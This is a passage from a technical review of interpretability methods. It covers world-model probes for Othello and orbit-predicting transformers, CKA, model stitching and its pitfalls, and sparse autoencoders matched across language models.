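The split scores could also arise because states with the same legal moves tend to be similar in other ways. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. Pairs of these positions are on average 1.3 steps apart, while the other pairs are 2.3 steps apart. A network that only treated nearby positions alike would therefore show the same difference. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common than other boards. Comparing pairs of boards that differ in the same number of squares could separate the two explanations. Split scores for untrained networks, which the published table omits, would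 also help.

### How a probe can still recover the board

A network trained on Othello was already a standard example of a network that had learned more than its task seemed to require. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer on Othello moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they could read the full board from its activations with nonlinear probes. When they edited the activations to change a disc on this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Neel Nanda and others then found that linear probes also work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), this network has 25 million parameters, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

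A linear probe shows what information the features contain, and the edits show that the network uses the board to predict moves. Neither shows which functions the network will learn from 100 examples of a different task, so these results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, despite appearing to contradict them.

A small calculation shows how the results can differ. Suppose a network's last layer holds two patterns, each +1 or −1. Pattern q, which determines the legal moves, has a size of 1 in the activations, while pattern z, which describes the rest of the board, has a size of only 0.2. The new task depends on z, but q and z happen to agree in all the examples available. If we train a new readout by gradient descent, starting from weights of zero, it reaches the solution with the smallest weights that fit the examples:

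answer = sign(0.96q + 0.04z)

The readout follows q whenever q and z disagree. Training longer on the same examples doesn't change this, but adding examples in which they disagree would train the readout to use z. Researchers usually train a linear probe on many positions, including many such examples, so the probe can recover z perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues' checks partly fit this explanation. The transformer's D-IB in Othello rose only from 0.59 to 0.63 when they increased the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500, but it rose from 0.36 to 0.85 when they increased the number of examples from 10 to 500. However, with more examples, R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58, so the network became more likely to give different answers for move sequences that lead to the same board.

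In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation for why the network represents the whole board, but some parts better than others. They divide the training signal for the features at a given move into three parts. The first comes directly from predicting the next move. The second comes from later moves, because a transformer can refer back to features it computed earlier. The third comes from applying the same weights at every move, so a computation that is useful at one point in the game also takes place at others.

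They retrained an Othello network and measured how much each part contributed to its features for individual squares. The direct signal helped the network represent squares that affect which moves are legal next, but had no detectable effect on the other squares. The other two parts did help the network represent those squares. As expected, linear probes recovered the squares that matter for the next move better than the rest, and the difference grew in deeper layers. But they still recovered the rest better than chance. So the features can represent the whole board while giving more weight to the squares that determine the legal moves.

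Recovering the state at each moment also doesn't show that a network updates it by the right rule. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, study systems that predict the consequences of actions in order to control something. They call such a system faithful if it preserves all the information about the state and if predicting from its features gives the same result as letting the world change and then computing the features:

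f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here s is the state, a the action, f the true rule, r the map from states to features, and f̂ the learned rule. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, adding noise to the rule while keeping the features perfect lowered performance on the task, although probes still recovered the state perfectly. In tests of three kinds of trained system on simple simulated tasks, none solved a task by modelling its dynamics faithfully. Some scored well even though their predictions went wrong after a few steps.

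Some evidence suggests that, for Othello, the network's activations reflect the rules as well as the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report that linear probes accurately separate legal from illegal moves. The probes could also identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, failed to trap any of the opponent's discs or was out of turn.

### Kepler and Newton in small transformers

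In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer in the orbit experiment failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up its inputs and training. They also argue that a few general changes produce networks with much better features for physics.

The first problem they identify is that each coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins. Each bin gets its own embedding, like a word in a language model, and these embeddings start out random. The embeddings of two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

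Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its embedding in the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. The R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. In the predicted coordinates, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points, one for each quarter of the circle. The force depends on distance, so it is hard to calculate from a poor representation of position.

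In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens (D) and bins (V):

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. At the scale of the original experiment, adding data brought diminishing returns, but reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

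The network may have had a precise map even though the R² for its embeddings was 0.86. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could store positions nonlinearly, and it must have had some precise way of handling them to predict orbits as well as it did. But fine-tuning on a small number of forces would plausibly be harder without a simple map.

A network that takes the coordinates themselves as inputs doesn't need to learn a map, but Vafa and colleagues found that bins gave better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate when a network uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step. A small error in a continuous position leads to a larger one later, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off. To make the network robust to such errors, they added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as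 the target. With a suitable amount of noise, networks with continuous inputs predicted better than networks with bins at every amount of training data tested, though without noise they could do worse when there was a lot of data.

The remaining change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time step Δt is short:

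next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, and it depends only on the current position if the star stays the same. A network with a long context can work out the ellipse from the earlier positions and continue along it, as Kepler did, without calculating the acceleration.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on single planets orbiting a fixed star. They then used linear probes to look in the activations for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probe.

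| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, probably because fitting a curve to many positions averages out errors. Training a network to predict orbits therefore does not particularly favor learning about forces if the network can use a long context. This may be why Vafa and colleagues' transformer, whose sequences contained 1,000 observations, predicted orbits well but forces badly.

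A summary written for the ICML conference goes further and describes the improved network in *From Kepler to Newton* as beginning "to infer the underlying gravitational forces". The only evidence for this is from linear probes, but the network with a context of two positions very probably does use the forces, because predicting accurately from two positions requires something equivalent to the acceleration.

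It is less clear whether this network would pass the test the original transformer failed. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks to predict forces or run the inductive bias probe on them. Their data were also simpler, with one planet, one time step and a star whose mass never varied. With the star's mass fixed, the force on a planet of unit mass depends only on its position, whereas in the original experiment a network also had to work out the masses.

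### What a failed transfer test shows

A network that fails on task B may still have learned pattern R. In Othello, edits to the internal board show that a network can use a pattern for its original task, while the inductive bias probe suggests that a similar network may not extrapolate by that pattern on a new task.

A network may fail because its features lack R. If so, a new readout should also fail at every layer, even with plenty of labelled examples. Fine-tuning on 100 examples is a much weaker test, because the features may have contained R while the network learned to use something else that fit the data.

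R may also be present in a form that fine-tuning doesn't reach. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, for example, Park (2026) trained transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received only an arbitrary code for each city and never its coordinates, but linear probes could recover the coordinates from the activations, so the features clearly carried a map.

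Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean. He took a network that had learned all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on examples of one task that included the new cities, mixed with old training data and a few examples from the other tasks. If the network had placed the new cities on its existing map, it should have been able to use them in every task. Fine-tuning on angles improved performance with the new cities across all the tasks, but fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Adding distance examples to those of another task often gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other task alone.

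After fine-tuning that included distances, a linear probe trained on the old cities located the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as after fine-tuning on other tasks. A network that had the new cities in its data from the start located them as well as any others, so the invented locations were not the problem. A network can therefore have a good map and still fail to use it when learning something new, depending on the task it is trained on. Park's evidence is correlational, and he does not identify the mechanism.

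A network can also fail a test because the researchers postulated the wrong state. In their main orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues included each planet's mass in the state. But a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so no network could work it out from the positions. They partly avoided this problem by rescaling the force vectors in one test and supplying two labelled points per trajectory in another. The experiment with two bodies of similar mass avoided it more fully, and the transformer still failed.

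The coordinates a network uses can affect how well it does on the orbit tasks. Vafa and colleagues point out that R-IB and D-IB depend only on which inputs share a state, not on how the network describes that state. This is true of the finite-state version, but the orbit version uses tasks that are linear functions of masses, positions and velocities. A Keplerian network might instead describe the same state by the ellipse and the planet's place on it. It would then have to learn a complicated nonlinear function from 100 examples, and could fail even though its features distinguish all the right states.

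In Othello, giving every board an independent random label creates a similar difficulty. Two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two with nothing in common. A network whose features describe the board square by square will tend to give similar boards the same label, which lowers its D-IB. This tendency helps on most tasks that people care about, such as counting discs, and the pretrained transformer did well on those tasks.

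Comparison with the oracle can't rule out these explanations, because the oracle receives the state directly. A better comparison would be a network with the same architecture and inputs, trained to output the state. If this network also failed the probe with 100 examples, the failure of a network trained only on orbits or moves would be weak evidence that it hadn't learned the state.

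## When two networks count as having the same representation

Another argument that a network has learned the relevant patterns starts from a comparison with other networks. Networks trained separately often end up with similar representations, where a representation is a layer's activations over many inputs. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, discuss two hypotheses based on such findings. One holds that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and the other that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Whether similar representations are evidence of shared input patterns depends on what "the same" means, and researchers use it in at least three senses:

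- **Geometry.** Inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.
- **Interchangeability.** The later layers of one network can do their job with the other network's activations.
- **Reliance.** The outputs of both networks depend on the same input patterns.

Researchers usually measure either the geometry or the interchangeability of a whole layer (or match single features between networks) and infer the other properties, including which input patterns the networks rely on. They do this because measuring reliance directly requires a list of patterns to alter, while measuring geometry or interchangeability doesn't.

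### Comparing geometry with CKA

A popular measure of geometry is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. One runs the same inputs through both networks and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. One then subtracts each column's average from its entries, and calculates

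CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The entries of YᵀX are proportional to the covariances between the units of one network and the units of the other. The same score results from calculating how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, as a dot product, and comparing the two sets of similarities. It runs from 0 to 1.

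If each network has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between them. In the c-and-s example, s matches c in 95% of training cases, so their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A network that represents only s and one that represents only c therefore have a CKA of 0.81 on the training data. On data where s is unrelated to the label, their CKA is 0. CKA thus depends on the inputs used to compute it, and it can be high just because two different patterns are correlated in those inputs.

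CKA stays the same if we reorder the units, rotate the activations or multiply them all by one number. It changes if we stretch some directions more than others, although different weights in the next layer could cancel the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to such stretching. They prove that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change gives the same score to all representations with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the activations are linearly independent. They also point out that the scale of a direction affects how a network trains.

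The drawback of CKA is that large directions dominate the score, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose c and s are unrelated, one network's features are s and 0.2c, and another's is s alone. Their CKA is 0.999, although the second network's feature carries no information about c and the first network could answer entirely from c by giving 0.2c a weight of 5. Suppose instead that two networks both have the features c and s, but one also has an unrelated feature of size 10 that its readout ignores. Their CKA is 0.01, although their answers may be identical.

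Both problems occur beyond such toy cases. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, cite an earlier finding that removing low-variance directions can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy while barely changing CKA. They also prove that moving part of the data far enough in one direction lowers CKA, even if the next layer ignores that direction. As the distance grows, CKA approaches a limit proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs left in place and is at most half. Moving a single outlier can have a similar effect. In experiments, they raised or lowered CKA without substantially changing the networks' behavior.

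Ding, Denain and Steinhardt report in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that widely used measures of geometry often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### How model stitching works

Model stitching tests interchangeability. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) puts the question as "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" The procedure has five steps:

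1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to some point, and the receiver's layers after some point.
3. Join them with a small map T, so that joined(x) = receiver_late(T(sender_early(x))).
4. Train only T.
5. Compare the joined network's accuracy with the receiver's own.

Only T is trained, whereas Yosinski and colleagues trained new upper layers on top of the ones they copied. T is usually affine, which means it computes weighted sums and adds constants. In a CNN, it applies the same weighted sums at every position in the image. T is kept this simple because a more powerful map could do much of the task itself.

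Researchers train T with different objectives. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) compares three existing objectives with a new one, functional latent alignment.

| Objective | What T learns to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Hard-label matching | The correct label, at the joined network's output |
| Soft-label matching | The receiver's own output for the same input |
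| Direct matching | The receiver's own activations at the point where the networks join |
| Functional latent alignment | The receiver's own activations at that point and at later layers, up to the readout |

Hard-label matching minimizes the usual classification loss and never consults the complete receiver. Direct matching needs no labels. It minimizes the average of

‖T(sender_early(x)) − receiver_early(x)‖

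and for a simple linear map, least squares gives the answer without iterative training. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that training the map can otherwise make the results unstable.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about stitching in *Model Stitching*. They found that in small ResNets, activations from a late layer of the sender could replace those of a much earlier layer in the receiver, and the stitched network still had high accuracy. They suggested that the map was producing activations that differed from those the receiver normally gets but led to similar answers.

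### Stitching c to s

Suppose the sender's only feature is s, and the receiver's only feature is c, from which it answers by taking the sign. We join them just before the readout with the identity map, which leaves its input unchanged. The receiver's readout now gets s instead of c:

answer = sign(s)

The joined network scores 95% on the training data and 50% once s is unrelated to the label. The receiver alone scores 100% on both. Stitching therefore lowers accuracy on the training data by only 5 points, even though the two networks rely on entirely different patterns. If s matched the label in every training case, stitching would not lower training accuracy at all.

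Training the map would not help. Hard-label matching can't beat 95%, because the map's only input is s. Direct matching gives 0.9s, which has the same sign as s. Requiring good stitching in both directions, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) does in its definition of functional similarity for a given task, doesn't help either. Sending c to a network that reads s works just as well on the training data, and scores 100%.

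We could detect the difference using data in which c and s are unrelated, even if we retrained the map on that data. But we would know to collect such data only if we already suspected that s was involved.

### Networks that classify by digit or by colour

Smith and colleagues built a version of this case with real networks. They gave each digit in MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, its own background colour, so that either the digit or the colour was enough to determine the label. They trained ResNet-18s on altered versions of these pictures to control which pattern each network learned. They trained one network to classify digits against random colours, another to classify the colour behind random digits, and a third to classify the colour of patches with no digit.

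They trained and tested the map on the original pictures, where digit and colour always match. They counted two networks as compatible if the joined network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone. The table gives average accuracies for networks joined before the first residual block (a group of layers).

| Network | Alone | As sender to the digit network | As receiver from the digit network |
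|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, on random colours | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour, behind random digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour, with no digits | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Digit and colour always matching | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |

By this test, the networks that had learned colour were compatible with the one that had learned digits. This was also true at the four other places where the researchers joined them.

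Stitching is hard to defend as a way to decide which of two representations is better, though some people also use it for this because a joined network sometimes outperforms the receiver. In the table, activations from the patch network raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and activations from the digit network raised the patch network's from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each would count as better than the other. Joining the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so the map was doing more than translating one representation into another.

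These results show that networks can pass the test while using different patterns, but not that their features carry different patterns. The pictures contained digits, and the activations of a network that learned only colour may still contain information about them. Even on an untrained ResNet-18, linear probes classified greyscale digits with 83% to 98% accuracy, depending on the layer. The map could have extracted the digit information and passed it on.

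To rule that out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They used plain colour patches to train and test a map from the patch network to a receiving network trained only on greyscale digits. The joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy wherever they joined it, compared with the receiving network's 99.0% on digits. The receiving network had never been trained to classify colours, and the activations no longer contained any information about digits.

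This is an unusual use of stitching, as they acknowledge, because the map learns a task that the receiver was not trained on. It's weaker evidence against stitching as normally practised than the experiment on matching digits and colours, but it shows more clearly what the map can do.

### Separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds when the sender's activations form a well-separated cluster for each class. The map then only has to move each cluster to a place the receiver assigns to the right class, and it doesn't matter which input pattern separated the clusters.

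One of their experiments tests this with one network and one set of pictures. They joined a digit network to itself and shifted the labels by one, so the map had to make the receiver classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The network must represent a 0 and a 1 differently, or it could not tell them apart. Yet when they joined it at later layers, the shifted network was about as accurate as the original. For greyscale digits, it always lost some accuracy when joined at early layers.

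They also replaced the sender with random clusters. For each class, they drew a random point in activation space and scattered examples around it. These clusters of noise were fully compatible with the digit network. As they widened each cluster, the accuracy of a receiver that scored 98% on its own task fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, as one would expect if separation between the classes is what matters.

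Larger networks gave similar results. The next table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50s on the sender's task. Geirhos and colleagues made the Stylized-ImageNet dataset to discourage reliance on texture. The birdsong network classifies pictures of sound recordings from ten kinds of bird.

| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Readout | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
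| ImageNet → Stylized-ImageNet | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clusters of noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

Each column heading names the part of the receiver just after the join. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, or on ordinary ImageNet in the top row. Stitching studies normally use a much easier baseline, the receiver's accuracy on the pictures in the test. By that standard, the networks in the two middle rows would count as compatible in every column, because the receivers alone scored only about 7% on those pictures.

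The birdsong result is less surprising than it sounds because it beats the baseline only when the networks join just before the readout, where only a linear layer of the receiver remains. A linear map followed by a linear readout is a linear probe, and the ImageNet network had been trained on those ten classes. The noise result is more informative because the noise passed through several of the receiver's nonlinear layers, and the receiver still sorted it into the right classes.

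The researchers also joined the encoder of an image-compressing network trained on pictures of clothes to the decoder of another trained on digits. Given pictures of clothes, the combined network produced shapes that looked like digits, though the researchers judged this by eye.

Not every attempt to join two networks worked. Activations from the Stylized-ImageNet network never brought the ImageNet network near its usual accuracy, and noise gave varied results with another architecture, VGG19. Smith and colleagues caution that a failure may only mean that training did not find a good map. They trained each map in the table for 20 passes through the data and did not tune the settings.

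As a control, they tried untrained senders. Several succeeded, including one that gave 100% accuracy on colour patches at every layer. They conclude that the map and the receiver together act as "a complex but fixed probe" of the sender's activations.

### Matching the receiver's own activations

If the problem is that the map can place clusters anywhere the receiver gives the right answer, one remedy is to make the map reproduce the receiver's usual activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) argues for this approach, called direct matching, for that reason.

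They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and applied two checks to each measure. Within a network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their starting weights, every layer should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the other network. The table shows how often the correct layer scored highest on each measure. One can score direct matching either by how closely the map reproduces the receiving network's activations or by the joined network's accuracy.

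| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Hard-label matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by closeness | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |

Under hard-label matching, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. This happened even though training began from the direct-matching map, which never makes this error. None of the measures paired layers well between transformers, where random guessing among the 12 layers would be right 8% of the time.

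To find out what had gone wrong, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell the receiver's usual activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the activations that hard-label matching produced from the usual ones. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its activations looked ordinary. This supports what Hernandez and colleagues suspected and fits the results with noise.

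Direct matching also did well when the researchers compared it with differences in probe accuracy. They reduced the number of independent directions in a layer and checked whether each measure reflected the reduction. Across three datasets and both architectures, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching by accuracy and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. But a probe measures what information the features contain, so these correlations don't show how well either measure tracks what the network relies on.

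Direct matching can still fail to distinguish patterns that occur together. If s equals c in every training case, a map from s to c reproduces the receiver's activations exactly, and those activations are ones the receiver normally produces. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, so it did barely better than chance on ordinary pictures. They then connected it to a receiver trained on ordinary pictures, and trained and tested the map on pictures with the added pixel. At the deeper layers, all four objectives, including direct matching, gave high similarity.

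### Inputs that the sender represents identically

Their own repair uses direct matching or another of the objectives, but trains the map on different inputs. The idea is to find pictures that the sender can't tell from the training pictures, and to check whether the receiver treats them as the same too. They make these pictures in much the same way as feature visualization:

1. Run a training picture x through the sender and record its activations where the networks will join.
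2. Start a new picture x′ from random noise.
3. Change the pixels of x′ by small steps to reduce ‖sender_early(x′) − sender_early(x)‖ / ‖sender_early(x)‖.
4. Stop after 200 steps, when the sender's activations for x′ and x are almost the same.

They call x and x′ identically represented inputs. They train the map on the new pictures to match the receiver's own response to x′, then test the joined network on ordinary pictures.

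The c-and-s example shows why this works. The sender's only feature is s, so x′ must have the same s as x, but nothing constrains its c, which stays random if it starts random. Direct matching now has to predict a random c from s, and its best option is to always output 0. On ordinary data the receiver then gets 0 for every input, so its accuracy falls from 95% to chance, 50%, even though s and c are still correlated in the test data.

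The repair doesn't work with hard-label matching. Each x′ keeps the label of x, so the map can learn to predict the label from s, and the joined network still scores 95%. The other three objectives use the receiver's response to x′, which reveals the missing pattern.

To score the result, Athanasiadis and colleagues compare the class probabilities that the receiver gives alone (g) with those of the joined network (h):

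agreement = g·h / max(g·g, h·h)

Agreement is a stricter measure than accuracy because it compares all the probabilities for each picture. The experiment used four ResNet-18 senders, each joined to the same CIFAR-10 receiver. The senders were the receiver itself, a network with the same training from a different random start, a network that had learned its features without labels, and the network that relied on coloured pixels. With the new pictures and any of the three suitable objectives, agreement for the pixel network quickly dropped to chance. Agreement fell more steeply the more a sender's training differed from the receiver's. Ordinary stitching did not show this pattern.

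Another experiment tested whether the map could use a pattern that neither network had learned. The sender was trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10. The researchers added pixels that indicated the class only to the pictures used for the map, then measured how much agreement fell when they swapped those pixels between classes. With ordinary stitching, maps trained with every objective used the pixels. With the new pictures, the drop in agreement was much smaller, and often close to zero, except under hard-label matching.

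Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that robust networks, which train on pictures altered to cause mistakes, are functionally similar to ordinary networks. Under the repaired test, the two kinds were less similar than ordinary stitching had suggested, and pairs of robust networks were the most similar.

### What the repaired test depends on

The new pictures have to keep what the sender represents and vary the rest. Athanasiadis and colleagues checked that they keep what the sender represents by joining a network to itself, giving one half the original picture and the other half the new version. Agreement was nearly perfect with direct matching. With hard-label matching, it fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and noticeably on larger pictures from 100 ImageNet classes.

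To vary the rest, the test has to start x′ from noise. If x′ started as a copy of x, the sender's activations would already match, no pixel would change, and the test would reduce to ordinary stitching. But starting from noise produces pictures unlike any photograph, and the receiver may respond to them oddly for reasons unrelated to the patterns it uses in photographs. Two networks that both recognize birds by their outlines could then fail the test. This may partly explain why agreement fell even when the sender and receiver differed only in their random initialization. The results for robust networks are consistent with this, since earlier studies found that ordinary networks differ in which odd pictures they treat alike and that robust training reduces these differences.

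The researchers also assume that training on ordinary pictures leads to a single best map, so that any change under the new pictures reveals a mismatch. If several maps fit the ordinary pictures equally well, a change might only mean that another of them fits the new pictures better. Training can also fail. On a large vision transformer, soft-label matching could not recover the trivial map from the network to itself, which the researchers count as a failed check.

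No objective was best in every test. Direct matching was the most effective at keeping unfamiliar pixels out of the map in a small transformer, while soft-label matching generally found more similarity between transformers but kept fewer of those pixels out. All the tests used image classifiers, and the researchers concede that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for checking any of these measures.

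### Shared features and shared reliance

Even a repaired test that worked perfectly would leave out the sender's readout, so it would not show how the sender reaches its answers. In each pair of networks below, from the c-and-s example, one network answers by c and the other by s. The table gives the CKA of their features on the training data and how often the joined network's answers match the receiver's own.

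| Sender | Receiver | CKA | Ordinary direct matching | Repaired direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has only s | Has only c | 0.81 | 95% | 50% |
| Has c and s, answers by s | Has only c | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Has only c | Has c and s, answers by s | 0.95 | 95% | 95% |

The repaired test detects only the difference in the top row. In the middle row, although the sender's own readout would have followed s, the sender's features also carry c, so the new inputs preserve c and the map passes it on.

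In the bottom row, the new inputs keep c and vary s. The map learns to supply c and set s to 0, so the receiver relies on c, as it did in the suppression test. Its answers still match its usual ones 95% of the time because c and s usually agree. Comparing probabilities would probably give a lower score, since the sum that determines the answer has a magnitude of only 0.2 instead of the usual 1.2.

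The measures therefore support different conclusions about shared patterns:

- A high CKA shows that the largest differences between activations arrange these inputs in similar ways. Different patterns can produce the same arrangement if they go together in the data.
- Success with hard-label matching shows that the sender's activations separate the classes in a way that the map and the receiver can use, and nothing about which pattern separates them.
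- Success with ordinary direct matching shows that the receiver's activations are predictable from the sender's on inputs like these.
- Success with the repaired test is evidence that the sender's features carry most of what the receiver needs at that layer, including when patterns that usually go together come apart.

The last of these comes closest to showing that two networks share a pattern in their features, though it doesn't identify the pattern. As with frozen transfer, finding out whether both networks rely on the pattern requires testing each complete network with its own readout.

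## Features matched across networks and what the match predicts

Comparing whole layers can't identify which pattern two networks share, so researchers also try to match single features. Units are hard to match because one unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. In recent work on language models, researchers therefore break the activations down into a much larger set of features, then look for the same features in different models.

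### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

A layer with 2,000 units can carry far more than 2,000 patterns if only a few of them are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them by approximating each list of activations, a, as a sum:

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, and each d is a direction in the space of activations and one entry in the dictionary. An encoder computes the strengths z from a. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimize

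‖a − reconstruction‖² + λ × (|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one input. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths. Each entry serves as a feature, and researchers usually describe it by looking at the inputs for which its strength is highest.

This objective doesn't refer to any particular input pattern. Suppose a layer represents a bird by the direction u and water by the direction v, and birds and water always appear together. A single entry along u + v reconstructs the activations as well as two separate entries, with only one strength above zero, so training will favor it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that, without further assumptions, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate features that always occur together.

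### One dictionary for several models

One way to match features is to train a dictionary for each model and pair up the entries afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models from different families, each with roughly a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but all four share the same feature numbering, so feature 500 should respond to the same thing in every model.

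Two parts of the training encourage features to match across models. First, the models process the same text and share the same 128 active features at each step, determined half the time by all the models jointly and otherwise by one model alone. Second, each model's feature strengths must also reconstruct the other models' activations, using those models' own feature directions.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When 128 features were selected for each model independently, about 59 were the same in all four models. Of the 50 places in the text that activated a feature most strongly, a median of 31.5 were the same in all four models, compared with 13.5 for separate dictionaries matched afterwards.

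Some of this agreement comes from the training objective. In an earlier, smaller run, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that models reconstruct each other. The dictionary described each model almost as well as before, but the variance that one model's strengths explained in another fell from 60.2% to 4.2%, and the overlap in top places fell from 20 of 50 to 10. So a common set of features can describe these models, but descriptions that have little in common across models can be about as accurate.

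In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) aligned the models before looking for features. They trained small maps, called adapters, that send each model's activations into a common space, where the same text should have the same position whichever model processed it. They then trained one sparse autoencoder, with 32 active features per input, in that space.

The Jaccard overlap measures agreement between two sets as the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The sets of features that two models activated on the same input had an overlap of about 0.6, or 24 shared features out of 32. The sets of inputs that most strongly activated each of 590 candidate features in different models had a median overlap of 0.569, which means that about 73% of the top inputs were the same if the sets were equal in size. The printed examples, such as a feature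 for nationalities, come from the high-overlap group, with overlaps of 0.82 and 0.85.

These figures are hard to interpret because the adapters had already moved matching texts close together. Any function of the common space, including a dictionary of random directions, will then give similar results for different models. Kim and colleagues give the overlap expected from random choices, about 0.001, but the overlap produced by random directions on the aligned activations would be a better baseline.

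They also chose their models for compatibility, and five of the nine candidates failed an initial test of whether a linear map could match their activations to those of a Llama model. The map found the right text among 4,096 for at least 98.6% of texts in the models that passed, and for at most 4.7% in those that failed. One model that failed was a Gemma 3 model, although a smaller Gemma 3 model was among the four that share a dictionary in *SharedSAE*. The two studies used different layers and methods, so a failure may be due to the layer or the map rather than a lack of common features.

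### Dictionaries that perform equally well

A claim that two networks share a feature assumes that retraining the dictionary would produce that feature again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, just 30% appeared in both runs. They suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model uses.

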